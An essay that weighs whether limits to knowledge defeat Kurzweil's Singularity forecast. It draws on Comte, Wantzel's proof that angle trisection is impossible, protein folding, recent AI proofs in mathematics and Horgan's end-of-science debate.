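# Limits to human knowledge as an objection to the singularity

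## Kurzweil's forecast and the objection from limits to knowledge

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a period centred on 2045 in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and technology changes too fast for unaided people to follow. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based this forecast on computing trends he had been charting for decades. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replying to the writer Kevin Kelly, compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He does not use the term to mean that anything becomes infinite.

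One of many objections to Kurzweil's forecast is that some of the knowledge it requires is out of reach, either for humans or for any reasoner. Judging this objection requires identifying the four places where the forecast depends on someone finding something out.

### The chain of claims

Kurzweil begins with the price of computing. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially, by a constant factor in each period, because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he estimated that price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum buys, doubles roughly every year.

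Kurzweil uses the human genome as one illustration. He says that in 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome expected the rest to take a century or longer. But a team that starts at that pace and doubles its output every year finishes in the fourteenth year, because the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on passes 10,000 at the fourteenth term.

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil restated the law and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. His chart ends in 2023, so this amounts to a doubling about every sixteen months. That is very fast growth, but doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000.

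The trend can continue only if engineers learn to build a new kind of computer each time the current kind nears its limits. Kurzweil counts five kinds so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and in 2005 he expected the sixth to be three-dimensional molecular circuits.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' step-by-step reconstruction of the forecast, cites a passage in which Kurzweil calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and ranks the software of intelligence as more critical. He expects to get that software by reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it, working out what each region computes, and writing programs that do the same. By his account, scanning resolution was doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions,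 and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades.

The missing knowledge here is the set of principles by which a brain produces intelligence, and people have to find it without help from any superior machine. Kurzweil describes his whole story as "predicated" on our ability to understand our own intelligence. A year later, he told Kelly that the brain is not the only source of intelligent algorithms, and that until very recently it had not been a major one. If so, the forecast needs workable principles from any source, which is a weaker requirement than a finished science of the brain. The difference matters because parts of that science remain open. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes a line from the 2024 book in which Kurzweil gives researchers the next two decades to work out how detailed an emulation of a brain has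 to be.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a human judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This is his best-known date apart from 2045, and his 2024 book keeps it. For the forecast to hold, somebody must learn by then how to combine the hardware and the principles into a program with the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop quickly but never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware, so it is unclear why the two should be ready at the same time.

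The step from 2029 to 2045 rests on a calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs as follows.

- All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. (This matches Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 for one brain, multiplied by some ten billion people.)
- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend at least 10^12 dollars a year on computing. That makes 10^9 purchases of a thousand dollars each, and so at least 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity every year, as much as the whole of humanity.
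- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26. The same spending then adds 10^35 a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the Singularity at the last of these stages because he thinks the earlier ones are not profound enough. AI Impacts remarks that the calculation provides no reason to place the break at a factor of a billion rather than a factor of one.

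Kurzweil expects machines in those years to improve their own designs as well as gain capacity, adopting an idea that the statistician I. J. Good described four decades earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil argues that once machines can do engineering as well as people do, they will have access to their own designs and will improve them in a cycle that runs faster and faster.

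In this last step, machines take over the work of discovery from people. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would design all the later ones, on principles that he declined to guess at. So machines have to discover a long series of designs, each better than the one that produced it. The 2024 book keeps 2045 as the date and emphasizes merger more. Kurzweil now describes the Singularity as the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power of their biological brains.

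### The objection in its bare form

Without its examples, the objection from limits to knowledge has three lines:

1. The forecast requires some piece of knowledge, K.
2. K is out of reach.
3. Therefore the forecast fails.

The logic is sound, but it is hard to find a K that makes both premises true, because the forecast does not require knowing many of the things that are unknowable. Kurzweil points out that nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, yet the laws of thermodynamics let us reliably predict the behavior of the gas as a whole. Similarly, he says, we cannot foresee which company or technical standard will win, but we can foresee what computing in general will cost. Technology may not resemble a gas in this respect, since its progress depends on people having new ideas, and they could run out. But the example does show that a forecast may not depend on a particular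 unknowable fact.

The phrase "out of reach" also needs defining. A limit on knowledge, as used here, is a lasting reason why a given kind of reasoner cannot answer some question. Critics of the Singularity appeal to three kinds of limit, which apply to different parts of the chain.

A human limit comes from how the human mind is built and might not apply to a different kind of mind. Almost no one can repeat a sixty-digit number after hearing it once, for example, but a voice recorder can. Such limits threaten the reverse engineering of the brain, because people must do all or most of that work before machines can take over. The limits matter much less after that. Kurzweil himself defines the Singularity by a human limit, as the point at which unaided people can no longer follow what is happening. A critic who says that humans will never understand the technology of 2050 is therefore agreeing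 with him.

Universal limits come from logic or physics and hold for every reasoner, human or machine. For example, nobody on Earth can know what is happening on the surface of the Sun at this moment, because light takes about eight minutes to arrive and no instrument can shorten the wait. Universal limits are most relevant to the growth of intelligence after 2029, where limits specific to humans no longer help the critic. They are harder to use against the claim that machines will match people. Human brains obey the same physics, so a critic would have to show that a brain can do something no machine can.

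Some limits leave knowledge attainable but make each further step take more effort than the last. A first reading of a long book turns up most of the misprints, a second turns up a few more, and the last misprint may take more hours to find than the first hundred did. Such a limit threatens the law of accelerating returns, and therefore Kurzweil's dates. Kurzweil and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disagreed about how fast understanding of the brain grows. A slowdown could also do more than delay the Singularity, because Kurzweil defines it by the speed of change. If the same inventions arrived one by one over five centuries, each generation would have time to get used to them, and there would be no Singularity in his sense.

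### Three objections that resemble it

Some critics expect the resources needed for exponential growth in computing to run out. In 2005 Kurzweil named this objection after Malthus, the economist who argued that population outgrows its food supply, and illustrated it with the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until the land could support no more. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints a long extract from Kurzweil's chapter, including his answer. Kurzweil grants that the growth must end, but he estimates that the limit is very high. One kilogram of matter, ideally organised and kept cool, contains about 10^25 atoms and could store about 10^27 bits. If each bit changed state 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10^42 calculations per second, some 10^16 times as many as all biological brains today. He estimates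 that the matter and energy of the solar system could support at least 10^70 calculations per second. Kurzweil concludes that the limits are "not very limiting".

These numbers are Kurzweil's own estimates for a machine that nobody has built. They are reasonable support for the claim that limits on matter and energy will not halt progress in computing early, but much weaker evidence against a limit on knowledge. The capacity to do 10^42 calculations per second does not determine which calculations are worth doing, and someone would first have to discover how to organise a kilogram of matter to do them.

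Other critics expect or hope that people will choose to stop. The best known is the computer scientist Bill Joy, who proposed around 2000 that humanity give up certain dangerous lines of research. At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Kurzweil responded that giving up the technologies would forfeit their benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban, and that the work would continue underground (The New Atlantis, 2009). This dispute is about what people will do with knowledge they could have.

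The third related objection is the fear that the outcome would be bad. Joy is again an example, because he accepts exponential change, the premise Kurzweil cares about most. Kurzweil recalls that he and Joy were nearly the only speakers at a 2003 conference on the future of life who allowed for such change at all, but that they disagreed over what it would bring. Someone with this fear thinks the Singularity can happen, whereas the objection from limits to knowledge is that it cannot, whether or not the result would be welcome.

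### What Kurzweil says in reply

The chapter of replies in Kurzweil's 2005 book has fourteen headings of the form "The Criticism from", on subjects ranging from software to theism, but none is about limits to knowledge. The 2024 sequel does not fill this gap. According to The New Republic, it returns at length to the problem of consciousness but does not answer the full range of critics again.

Three of the fourteen criticisms that Kurzweil answers come close to the objection from limits to knowledge. One holds that the brain is too complicated to model, and Kurzweil replies that its design is far simpler than it appears. Another, which he discusses under the Church-Turing thesis, cites problems that no computer can solve, and he replies that people cannot solve them in general either. Both replies address a definite argument, and whether they succeed depends on the details.

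Kurzweil gives a broader reply to what he calls the criticism from incredulity, which comes from people who simply do not believe that such changes could occur. His example is the chemist Richard Smalley, who dismissed the idea of tiny robots working in the bloodstream as "silly". In the text that Alan reprints, Kurzweil gives two explanations for such reactions. One is that scientists are trained to be cautious, so they judge the next step in their own field and ignore later generations of technology. The other is that people resist ideas that threaten their special place in nature, as they once resisted Copernicus and Darwin. He also asks how believable today's technology would have seemed a century ago.

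By 2009 Kurzweil was supporting the point with a list of things computers had done after critics declared them impossible. The reporter for The New Atlantis thought the point was important and agreed that incredulity is a weak argument that events have often refuted. He also complained that Kurzweil was picking "really low-hanging fruit" and not addressing his strongest critics.

The complaint is fair as far as limits to knowledge are concerned. Explaining why people doubt a forecast does not show that they are wrong, and a list of refuted sceptics counts against a new sceptic only if his grounds are no better than theirs. Smalley's one word contains no argument for Kurzweil to refute. But the history of wrong predictions does not refute a critic who can name what will stay unknown and explain why.

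## What past failure can show, and what an argument for a limit must add

The simplest reason to think some knowledge is out of reach is that people have looked for it and failed. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how a physical brain produces conscious experience, and researchers began trying to build machines with general human intelligence in the 1950s. A critic of Kurzweil may make an appeal to past failure, inferring from such records that people will never find the missing knowledge.

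Inferring a limit from past failure is sensible up to a point. A lost ring may well be in the house if one person has spent ten minutes looking in the kitchen, but it probably isn't if six people have spent a week going through every room. A failed search is stronger evidence when it is long, when many people and a lot of money go into it, and when the searchers look in different places, since repeating the same search adds little. A problem that yields a partial result every few years also looks less like a barrier than one on which every attempt fails at the same step.

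The record of failure must also be accurate, and it is sometimes wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a public catalogue of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, two enthusiasts used a language model to prove one that the catalogue listed as open. A few hours after they posted the proof, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind then checked 700 problems listed as open and found forgotten solutions to nine.

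### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

Kurzweil's defenders can answer with their own list of things that experts declared impossible and other people then did. The standard example about knowledge comes from the French philosopher Auguste Comte. In 1835 he wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could hope to learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never have any means of studying their chemical composition. He thought their true average temperatures would also stay unknown.

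Comte argued for this limit, though people often tell the story as if he had noticed that nobody knew the answer and given up. He reasoned that sight is the only one of our senses that reaches the stars, so we cannot answer any question about them that does not come down to visual observation. He also did not treat past failure as decisive. In the same lesson he noted that nobody had yet measured the distance to a star, and he predicted that astronomers soon would. Friedrich Bessel published such a measurement three years later.

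*Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) traces how astronomers proved Comte wrong about the chemistry of the stars. A prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines. Joseph Fraunhofer had labelled the most prominent lines with letters, and by 1823 he had shown that bright stars such as Sirius and Betelgeuse have different patterns of lines. In the laboratory, heated sodium gives off bright lines at exactly the position of the dark lines Fraunhofer had marked D. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff deduced from this match that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, although they misidentified four.

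Comte was right that astronomers would have to rely on light, but he wrongly assumed that they could use it to learn only about geometry and motion. The first clues that they could learn more were published in 1817, eighteen years before his book appeared, and Hearnshaw concludes that Comte had not read them.

Finding out how much of each element a star contains took far longer. Progress stalled for about half a century after the 1860s because astronomers needed theories of the atom and of how hot gases absorb light, which physicists had not yet worked out. Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements in 1925, with much uncertainty, and reliable figures came around the middle of the century. A sceptic in 1900 could have cited nearly forty years of little progress as evidence that nobody would ever measure these quantities, but the prediction would have been wrong.

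Such cases show that a confident and intelligent person can be wrong about a limit, even with an argument, but not how often this happens, because people tend to remember the sceptics who turned out to be wrong. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why is this style of pessimism repeatedly wrong?*, one commenter objected that lists of refuted pessimists may be cherry-picked. Perpetual motion and travel faster than light remain impossible, and people have tried to escape ageing for thousands of years without success. The science writer John Horgan, who argues that the greatest discoveries are behind us, likewise rejects the reply "that's what they thought 100 years ago".

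The quality of the sceptic's reasons probably matters more than the length of either list. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that scientists who declared human flight impossible had simply made up their pessimism. Lord Kelvin, by contrast, carefully estimated from several sources that the Sun was around sixty million years old, and was wrong because of physics that nobody had yet discovered. Yudkowsky could think of only two famous cases of careful but mistaken pessimism, and he asked his readers for more.

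One reader mentioned crystals a single atom thick. Theorists had solid grounds for thinking these could not exist, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one, graphene, in 2004. As the reader understood it, the theory was correct for sheets of essentially infinite size and did not apply to small ones. This anecdotal evidence suggests that claims of impossibility backed by reasoning fail less often than those made without it, and that when they do fail, their assumptions usually have a gap.

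### What fifty years of failure are worth

A simple calculation shows how much a record of failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a problem has gone unsolved for 50 years, and at the start we thought there was a 20% chance that it was impossible to solve. Suppose also that a solvable problem has a 1% chance of being solved in any given year.

Such a problem stays unsolved for 50 years with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.605. We started with a probability of 0.20 that the problem is impossible, and the probability that it is solvable but still unsolved is 0.80 × 0.605 = 0.484. Given that it is still unsolved, the probability that it is impossible is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.484), or about 29%, so fifty years of failure have raised our estimate by nine percentage points.

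Now suppose that 5% of the remaining solvable problems of this sort are solved each year. The chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.062), or about 76%, that the problem is unsolvable. The two cases have the same record of failure and differ only in the assumed rate at which solvable problems are solved. The critic has to find that rate somewhere other than in the failure itself.

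Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an analysis for AI Impacts, gives a rough measure of how quickly mathematicians settle conjectures. Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and settled. They had a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about 0.6% of those still open were settled each year.

| Yearly chance that a solvable problem falls | Chance that it survives 50 years | "Impossible" after 50 years, starting from 20% |
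|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (Bergal's half-life) | 74% | 25% |
| 1% | 61% | 29% |
| 5% | 8% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 98% |

At Bergal's rate, half a century of failure is almost no evidence of a limit. She warns that the sample has biases. For example, people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and especially hard conjectures may be more notable. The rate for building intelligent machines or understanding brains could also be quite different, and nobody has measured it.

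The calculation also leaves out problems that are solvable but have no chance of being solved until a missing tool or theory arrives, as was once true of finding the amounts of the elements in stars. Suppose we start with probabilities of 20% for "impossible", 20% for "not yet possible" and 60% for "solvable now at 5% a year". After 50 years of failure, they are about 45%, 45% and 10%. The failure makes "solvable now" much less likely, but it doesn't help us choose between "impossible" and "not yet possible", because failure was certain under both.

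### Three grounds for doubt

In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. She lists three reasons why scientists doubt that progress is possible and matches each with a kind of impossibility.

- A theorem rules the thing out. If the theorem describes the world correctly, a law of nature forbids it. Her basic example is that particles with mass cannot travel faster than light.
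- A calculation shows that the thing is possible in theory but not in practice. A detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and an improved detector would collapse into a black hole.
- Scientists have tried for a long time and made no progress. The corresponding impossibility is merely that the thing is not yet possible, because some theory or some data is missing. Her example is the dispute over what a measurement in quantum mechanics really is.

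She argues that nobody can conclude from a lack of progress that a limit is fundamental. She is almost as strict about theorems, because "no proof is ever better than its assumptions" and nobody can verify that a physical theory is exactly true. In her view, we can say only that, to our best current knowledge, nothing travels faster than light.

That is a reasonable position on certainty, but a forecast deals in probabilities. Someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 76% has learned something from the failure, even though it proved nothing. The three kinds of doubt also differ greatly in strength. An engineer who treats the speed of light as a limit has much stronger grounds than one who assumes that quantum measurement will puzzle people forever.

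Horvath, Rosas Fernandes and Idiart (2023), in *Limits and Epistemological Barriers to the Human Knowledge of the Natural World*, find it difficult to tell temporary limits from absolute ones even in physics. We have no direct observations of the universe before atoms formed, because no light from that time can reach us. But neutrinos and gravitational waves from earlier times could still reach a good enough detector, so, as with Comte's stars, an obstacle to one method of observation does not rule out another.

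Hossenfelder also warns that believing something is impossible can cause the failure that seems to confirm it, because people stop trying. The two enthusiasts in Quanta Magazine's account saw something similar with the model. It made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Years in which few people seriously attempt a problem should count for little in a calculation like the one above.

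### When a new kind of solver arrives

The yearly success rate in the calculation depends on who is trying as well as on the problem. After 50 years of failure at a rate of 1%, there is still a 71% chance that the problem is solvable. If the same kind of people carry on, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is about 7%. If a new kind of solver with a rate of 10% takes over, it is about 46%. The old record provides almost no evidence about which figure is right. Ten years of failure by the new solver would be more informative, and would raise the probability that the problem is impossible from 29% to about 54%.

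These figures treat "impossible" as a universal limit. A human limit might not stop the new solver at all.

Mathematics offers a test of what past failure can show, because AI systems began to solve open problems there in 2026. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of points in a plane could have more than a certain number of pairs exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians generally believed him. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A proof of the conjecture was therefore impossible. But eighty years of failed attempts to find one had not shown that, and they were no sign that the question was unanswerable.

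In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had produced a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, solving a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The result is among the most important that an AI system has produced, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported controversy around it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe that the proof is correct, but they had been closing in on a solution themselves and expected this prize problem to be solved next. This makes the result a less clear example of a new solver changing the rate at which problems are solved, because the human rate was already rising.

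Announcements of successes also don't show how many attempts failed. A DeepMind experiment from May, described in Quanta Magazine, is a better guide. The company's agent attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That is a striking result for one brief attempt, but the agent failed on the other 344. Many Erdős problems are obscure, so experts may not have spent much time on even those that have been open for decades. The evidence is still enough to show that past human failures in mathematics no longer predict what will happen next. Fields that depend on slow experiments may be different.

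### Trisecting an angle

Sometimes people fail at a task because it cannot be done. Greek geometers knew how to cut any angle in half using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, so they tried to cut angles into three equal parts with the same tools. *Unsolvable Problems Trisection of an Angle* (2001) names Hippias of Elis, in the fifth century BC, as one of the first to try. Hippias gave up on using only a compass and ruler and devised a curve, the quadratrix, which he could use to trisect angles exactly.

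Others kept trying with ruler and compass for more than two thousand years. Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, says that the vast majority of mathematicians had believed the task impossible since late antiquity. They were right, and long failure was presumably a large part of their evidence. But nobody had a proof until the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel published one in 1837.

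Wantzel worked out which lengths one can construct with a ruler and compass. A ruler draws straight lines and a compass draws circles, so each new point in a construction is where two lines, a line and a circle, or two circles cross. In algebra, finding such a point requires at most a quadratic equation, in which the highest power of the unknown is its square. The whole construction corresponds to a series of these equations, each using the results of earlier ones.

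The chain restricts which lengths the construction can produce. Wantzel showed that if it produces a length, the simplest equation with that length as a solution must have a degree (its highest power) of 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. The simplest equation is the one that can't be factored into equations of lower degree.

Now try to trisect an angle of 60 degrees. Anyone who could construct an angle of 20 degrees could also construct a length equal to its cosine, c. Trigonometry gives the equation 8c³ − 6c − 1 = 0, which does not break up into simpler ones. Its degree is 3, and 3 is not a power of two, so no sequence of steps with ruler and compass can produce c, however long or ingenious it is. (Some angles are easy. A right angle can be trisected, because 30 degrees is constructible. What does not exist is a method for every angle.)

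The proof showed why the attempts had failed and ruled out every construction that anyone might try in future, neither of which two thousand years of failure had done. It also settled an equally old problem, constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one, because this too leads to an equation of degree 3.

Wantzel's proof also showed how narrow the limit is. The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* points out that mathematicians proved a specific task impossible with specific tools. Hippias's curve still trisects angles exactly, and a ruler and compass can easily produce a trisection close enough for ordinary purposes such as carpentry.

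### Predicting the shape of a protein

For decades, predicting a protein's structure looked as unpromising as trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge, but researchers eventually succeeded. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By the early 1970s, Christian Anfinsen's experiments had shown that for many proteins the sequence of amino acids is enough to determine the shape, so in principle a scientist could work out the shape from the sequence.

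In practice nobody could do it reliably. Cyrus Levinthal had pointed out in 1969 that a chain has an enormous number of possible shapes, perhaps 10^300, so that trying them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe. From 1994 research groups tested their methods every two years in a blind contest, predicting structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The groups were well funded and tried many approaches, and for years their scores on the hardest proteins improved slowly. Then in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the contest's structures with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement. (Whether it explains how proteins fold is a separate question.)

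Levinthal's number is correct, but it is an obstacle only to exhaustive search, not to other methods of prediction. He knew this, because real proteins fold within seconds or minutes, which is too fast for them to try every shape. In Hossenfelder's terms, prediction was not yet possible in 1969, because researchers lacked a large collection of known structures and neural networks that could learn from it. The collection later grew to about 170,000 structures.

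Everyone who studied proteins knew that they fold, but nobody has ever seen a ruler and compass trisect an arbitrary angle. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 differ in a similar way. Human brains show that human-level intelligence, his forecast for 2029, is physically possible, so past failures to build it are weak evidence of a permanent barrier. We have no such example of an intelligence far beyond the human level, so a critic of the 2045 forecast has more room to argue that one cannot exist.

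### What kinds of thing are unknowable

If past failure is seldom enough to show a limit to knowledge, a critic needs a positive reason to think there is one. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in his book *Unknowability* (2009), sorted such reasons into logical, conceptual and in-principle ones.

Logical unknowability follows from what it means to know something. Suppose the number of hairs on Napoleon's head at noon on the day of Waterloo was even, and nobody ever knows this. Then the statement "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" is true. But no mind of any kind could know this statement, because a mind that did would know the number was even, which would make the second half false.

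Conceptual unknowability comes from the ideas involved. Nobody can fully describe today a theory that someone will first think of next year, because describing it would mean thinking of it now. In-principle limits depend on fundamental facts about the world or about computation. The delay in light from the Sun is one example. Alan Turing established another when he proved that no single procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

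These limits are well established, but Kurzweil has no reason to deny them, because they tend to have little to do with what his forecast requires. The forecast does require knowing things such as the principles behind human intelligence, but nobody has proved that these are unknowable.

### Five tests for an argument

A critic therefore can't refute the forecast just by showing that a limit exists. The cases above suggest five tests for an argument based on a limit.

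1. The argument must name a definite piece of knowledge that will stay out of reach. "Science cannot explain everything" is probably true, but it is compatible with any future at all, including Kurzweil's. Wantzel's theorem is about one exactly specified task, so anyone can check it.

2. It must give a cause. Without a cause the critic has only the record of failure, which is the same for a problem that is impossible and for one that is waiting for a new tool. The cause also has to block every route to the knowledge. Comte had a cause, and it left one open.

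3. There must be a reason why the cause applies to the reasoner in question. Wantzel's theorem stops people with a ruler and compass and does not stop people with a quadratrix. In the same way, a human limit may not apply to a machine, or to people with machine extensions.

4. The critic must prove that the Singularity needs this knowledge. Builders can do without an exact trisection, and biologists obtained the shapes of proteins without the exhaustive search that Levinthal showed to be hopeless. An engineer who wants a result can often get it from an approximation or by a different method.

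5. The ceiling must be low enough to matter. Aircraft cannot fly faster than light, but this has never troubled anyone who designs them. Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing, but he puts that limit far above anything his forecast needs. A critic has to find a ceiling below what the forecast requires.

Critics who appeal to rising costs can use the same tests with a small change. They need to name something that people and machines cannot discover by 2045 with the money and effort available, even if they could eventually.

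It would be unfair to demand a proof like Wantzel's for each test, since nobody, including Kurzweil, has such proofs about the future of technology. Good probabilities are enough. But an argument has to pass all five tests. If a critic is 80% confident on each test and the five are independent, the probability that the argument passes them all is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The same arithmetic applies to Kurzweil's forecast, which needs each of its own steps to be correct.

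## Horgan's case that the great discoveries have been made

The science writer John Horgan argues that scientists have already made their greatest discoveries and that only smaller ones remain. His main reason is that scientists have been so successful that they are running out of great things to discover. He published this thesis in his 1996 book, *The End of Science*, while on the staff of *Scientific American*. Ten years later, in his article *The Final Frontier*, he recalled that more than a dozen Nobel laureates had denounced it.

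### Limits, success and ironic science

In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, a summary that the website Edge published in 1997, Horgan begins with three universal limits and one human limit that scientists themselves have found. Under special relativity, neither matter nor information can travel faster than light. Quantum mechanics makes our knowledge of very small things slightly imprecise, and chaos theory implies that we cannot predict many larger events. Evolutionary biologists add that natural selection shaped human beings to breed, not to discover deep truths about nature.

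Horgan takes these limits seriously, but he considers past success a far greater barrier. Physicists have mapped reality from quarks to galaxies. With biologists, they have also put together a history that runs from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. Horgan believes that the map and the history are essentially true and will still stand in a thousand years. If so, nobody can discover them again, and later scientists can only fill in details. In his 2006 article, Horgan compared this to exploring the Earth. Now that explorers have mapped every continent, they may still find a new species of lemur, but they won't find dinosaurs living in a hidden cavern.

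The book did not define a great or "fundamental" discovery. In *A Talk by John Horgan*, a later part of the Edge summary, Horgan called this a serious shortcoming and proposed that a fact or theory is fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics and general relativity apply, as far as anyone knows, everywhere and always, while biological theories apply only to certain arrangements of matter on one planet over the past 3.5 billion years. Horgan even classes the discovery of the structure of DNA as "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for solving puzzles within an accepted theory, because it required no significant change to the theory of evolution.

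Horgan thinks most scientists who are too ambitious to spend their careers on details can only speculate about things that no experiment can check. He calls this speculation ironic science. Like philosophy or literature, it can be interesting and provoke discussion, but it does not converge on the truth. His main example is superstring theory, which describes all matter and energy as tiny vibrating strings. The strings are so small, he says, that probing them directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around. He also thinks some deep questions will never have answers. For example, nobody can work out how probable our universe was, because we have only one universe to examine.

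### "That's what they thought 100 years ago"

Horgan says that nine out of ten people who hear his thesis reply that scientists a century ago also thought they knew everything. They often mention a patent commissioner who supposedly resigned because everything had been invented. Horgan first responds that these stories are false. No American patent official resigned for that reason, and physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist.

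Horgan then argues that people expect rapid progress to continue because it has continued for as long as they can remember, but modern science is only a few hundred years old and its most spectacular results come from the last hundred. He thinks this period is a fluke, produced by an unusual combination of social, intellectual and political conditions. The historian Henry Adams had observed that science accelerates because knowledge leads to more knowledge. Drawing on Adams, Horgan added in 2006 that if science has a limit, it may be moving fastest just before reaching it.

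This is a good answer to anyone who treats Kurzweil's charts as proof, because a quantity that has doubled steadily until now looks the same whether or not a barrier lies just ahead. But the argument shows only that a barrier is possible, and it doesn't indicate when science would reach it. Horgan asks readers whether they expect rapid progress to continue forever or end, but Kurzweil's forecast requires it to last only about two more decades. That could happen even if the modern era's rapid progress is a fluke.

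### What physicists replied

Wiltshire, Smolin and colleagues debated the thesis with Horgan in *The Edge of the Coffee Table* (1998). David Wiltshire, a physicist who had worked in Stephen Hawking's group, thought the discussion should start with a list of open problems rather than comparisons with the 1890s. One of these problems concerns general relativity, among the firmest parts of Horgan's map. Hawking and Roger Penrose had proved that the theory breaks down under physically reasonable conditions, so it must be incomplete, and the theory that replaces it may be revolutionary.

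Wiltshire also doubted that anyone can tell in advance which problems are details. Astronomers in the nineteenth century knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. They treated this as a detail and looked for an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, to explain it. There was no such planet, and explaining the shift required general relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity.

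Wiltshire argued that much of what Horgan calls ironic science is ordinary science that still lacks data. He expected space-based detectors to provide the data within 30 or 40 years by picking up gravitational waves from the very early universe. Horgan called this a declaration of faith. Wiltshire answered that he had no attachment to any of the theories and trusted only that experiments would test them.

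Lee Smolin, another physicist in the exchange, had a theory about other universes that made a prediction observers could check, although Horgan includes the existence of other universes among his unanswerable questions. Smolin had proposed that new universes form from black holes and undergo a kind of natural selection, which sounds like pure ironic science. But he wrote that the version in his book would be ruled out if anyone found a neutron star twice as heavy as the Sun, and astronomers have since found neutron stars of about that mass. Smolin also admitted that Horgan had a point, because some of his colleagues enjoyed working on quantum gravity precisely because their ideas were not at risk from any test.

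Other critics have listed discoveries made since 1996. Why Evolution Is True's *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021) mentions dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson. Two of these are poor counterexamples, since astronomers had evidence of dark matter decades before the book and physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. Dark energy, the name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up, is a better one, because astronomers discovered that effect in the late 1990s. In his 2015 article *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, Horgan agreed that this discovery comes closest to contradicting him.

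The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating probably contradicts Horgan's prediction by his own definition of a great discovery, because the acceleration affects the whole universe. Horgan objected in 2006 that the discovery had not led to any theoretical breakthrough. But if a surprising observation does not count until somebody explains it, his prediction becomes very hard to refute.

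### The bet with Michio Kaku

Horgan has been more successful with a narrower prediction. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that no unified theory of physics would win a Nobel Prize by 2020. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), the bet covered superstring theory, membrane theory and any other theory describing all the forces of nature. Peter Woit's *2019 Physics Nobel Prizes Announced, John Horgan Wins* (2019) points out that the 2019 physics prize was the last before the deadline. It went to work on cosmology and to the discovery of a planet orbiting another star. The $2,000 stakes went to the Nature Conservancy.

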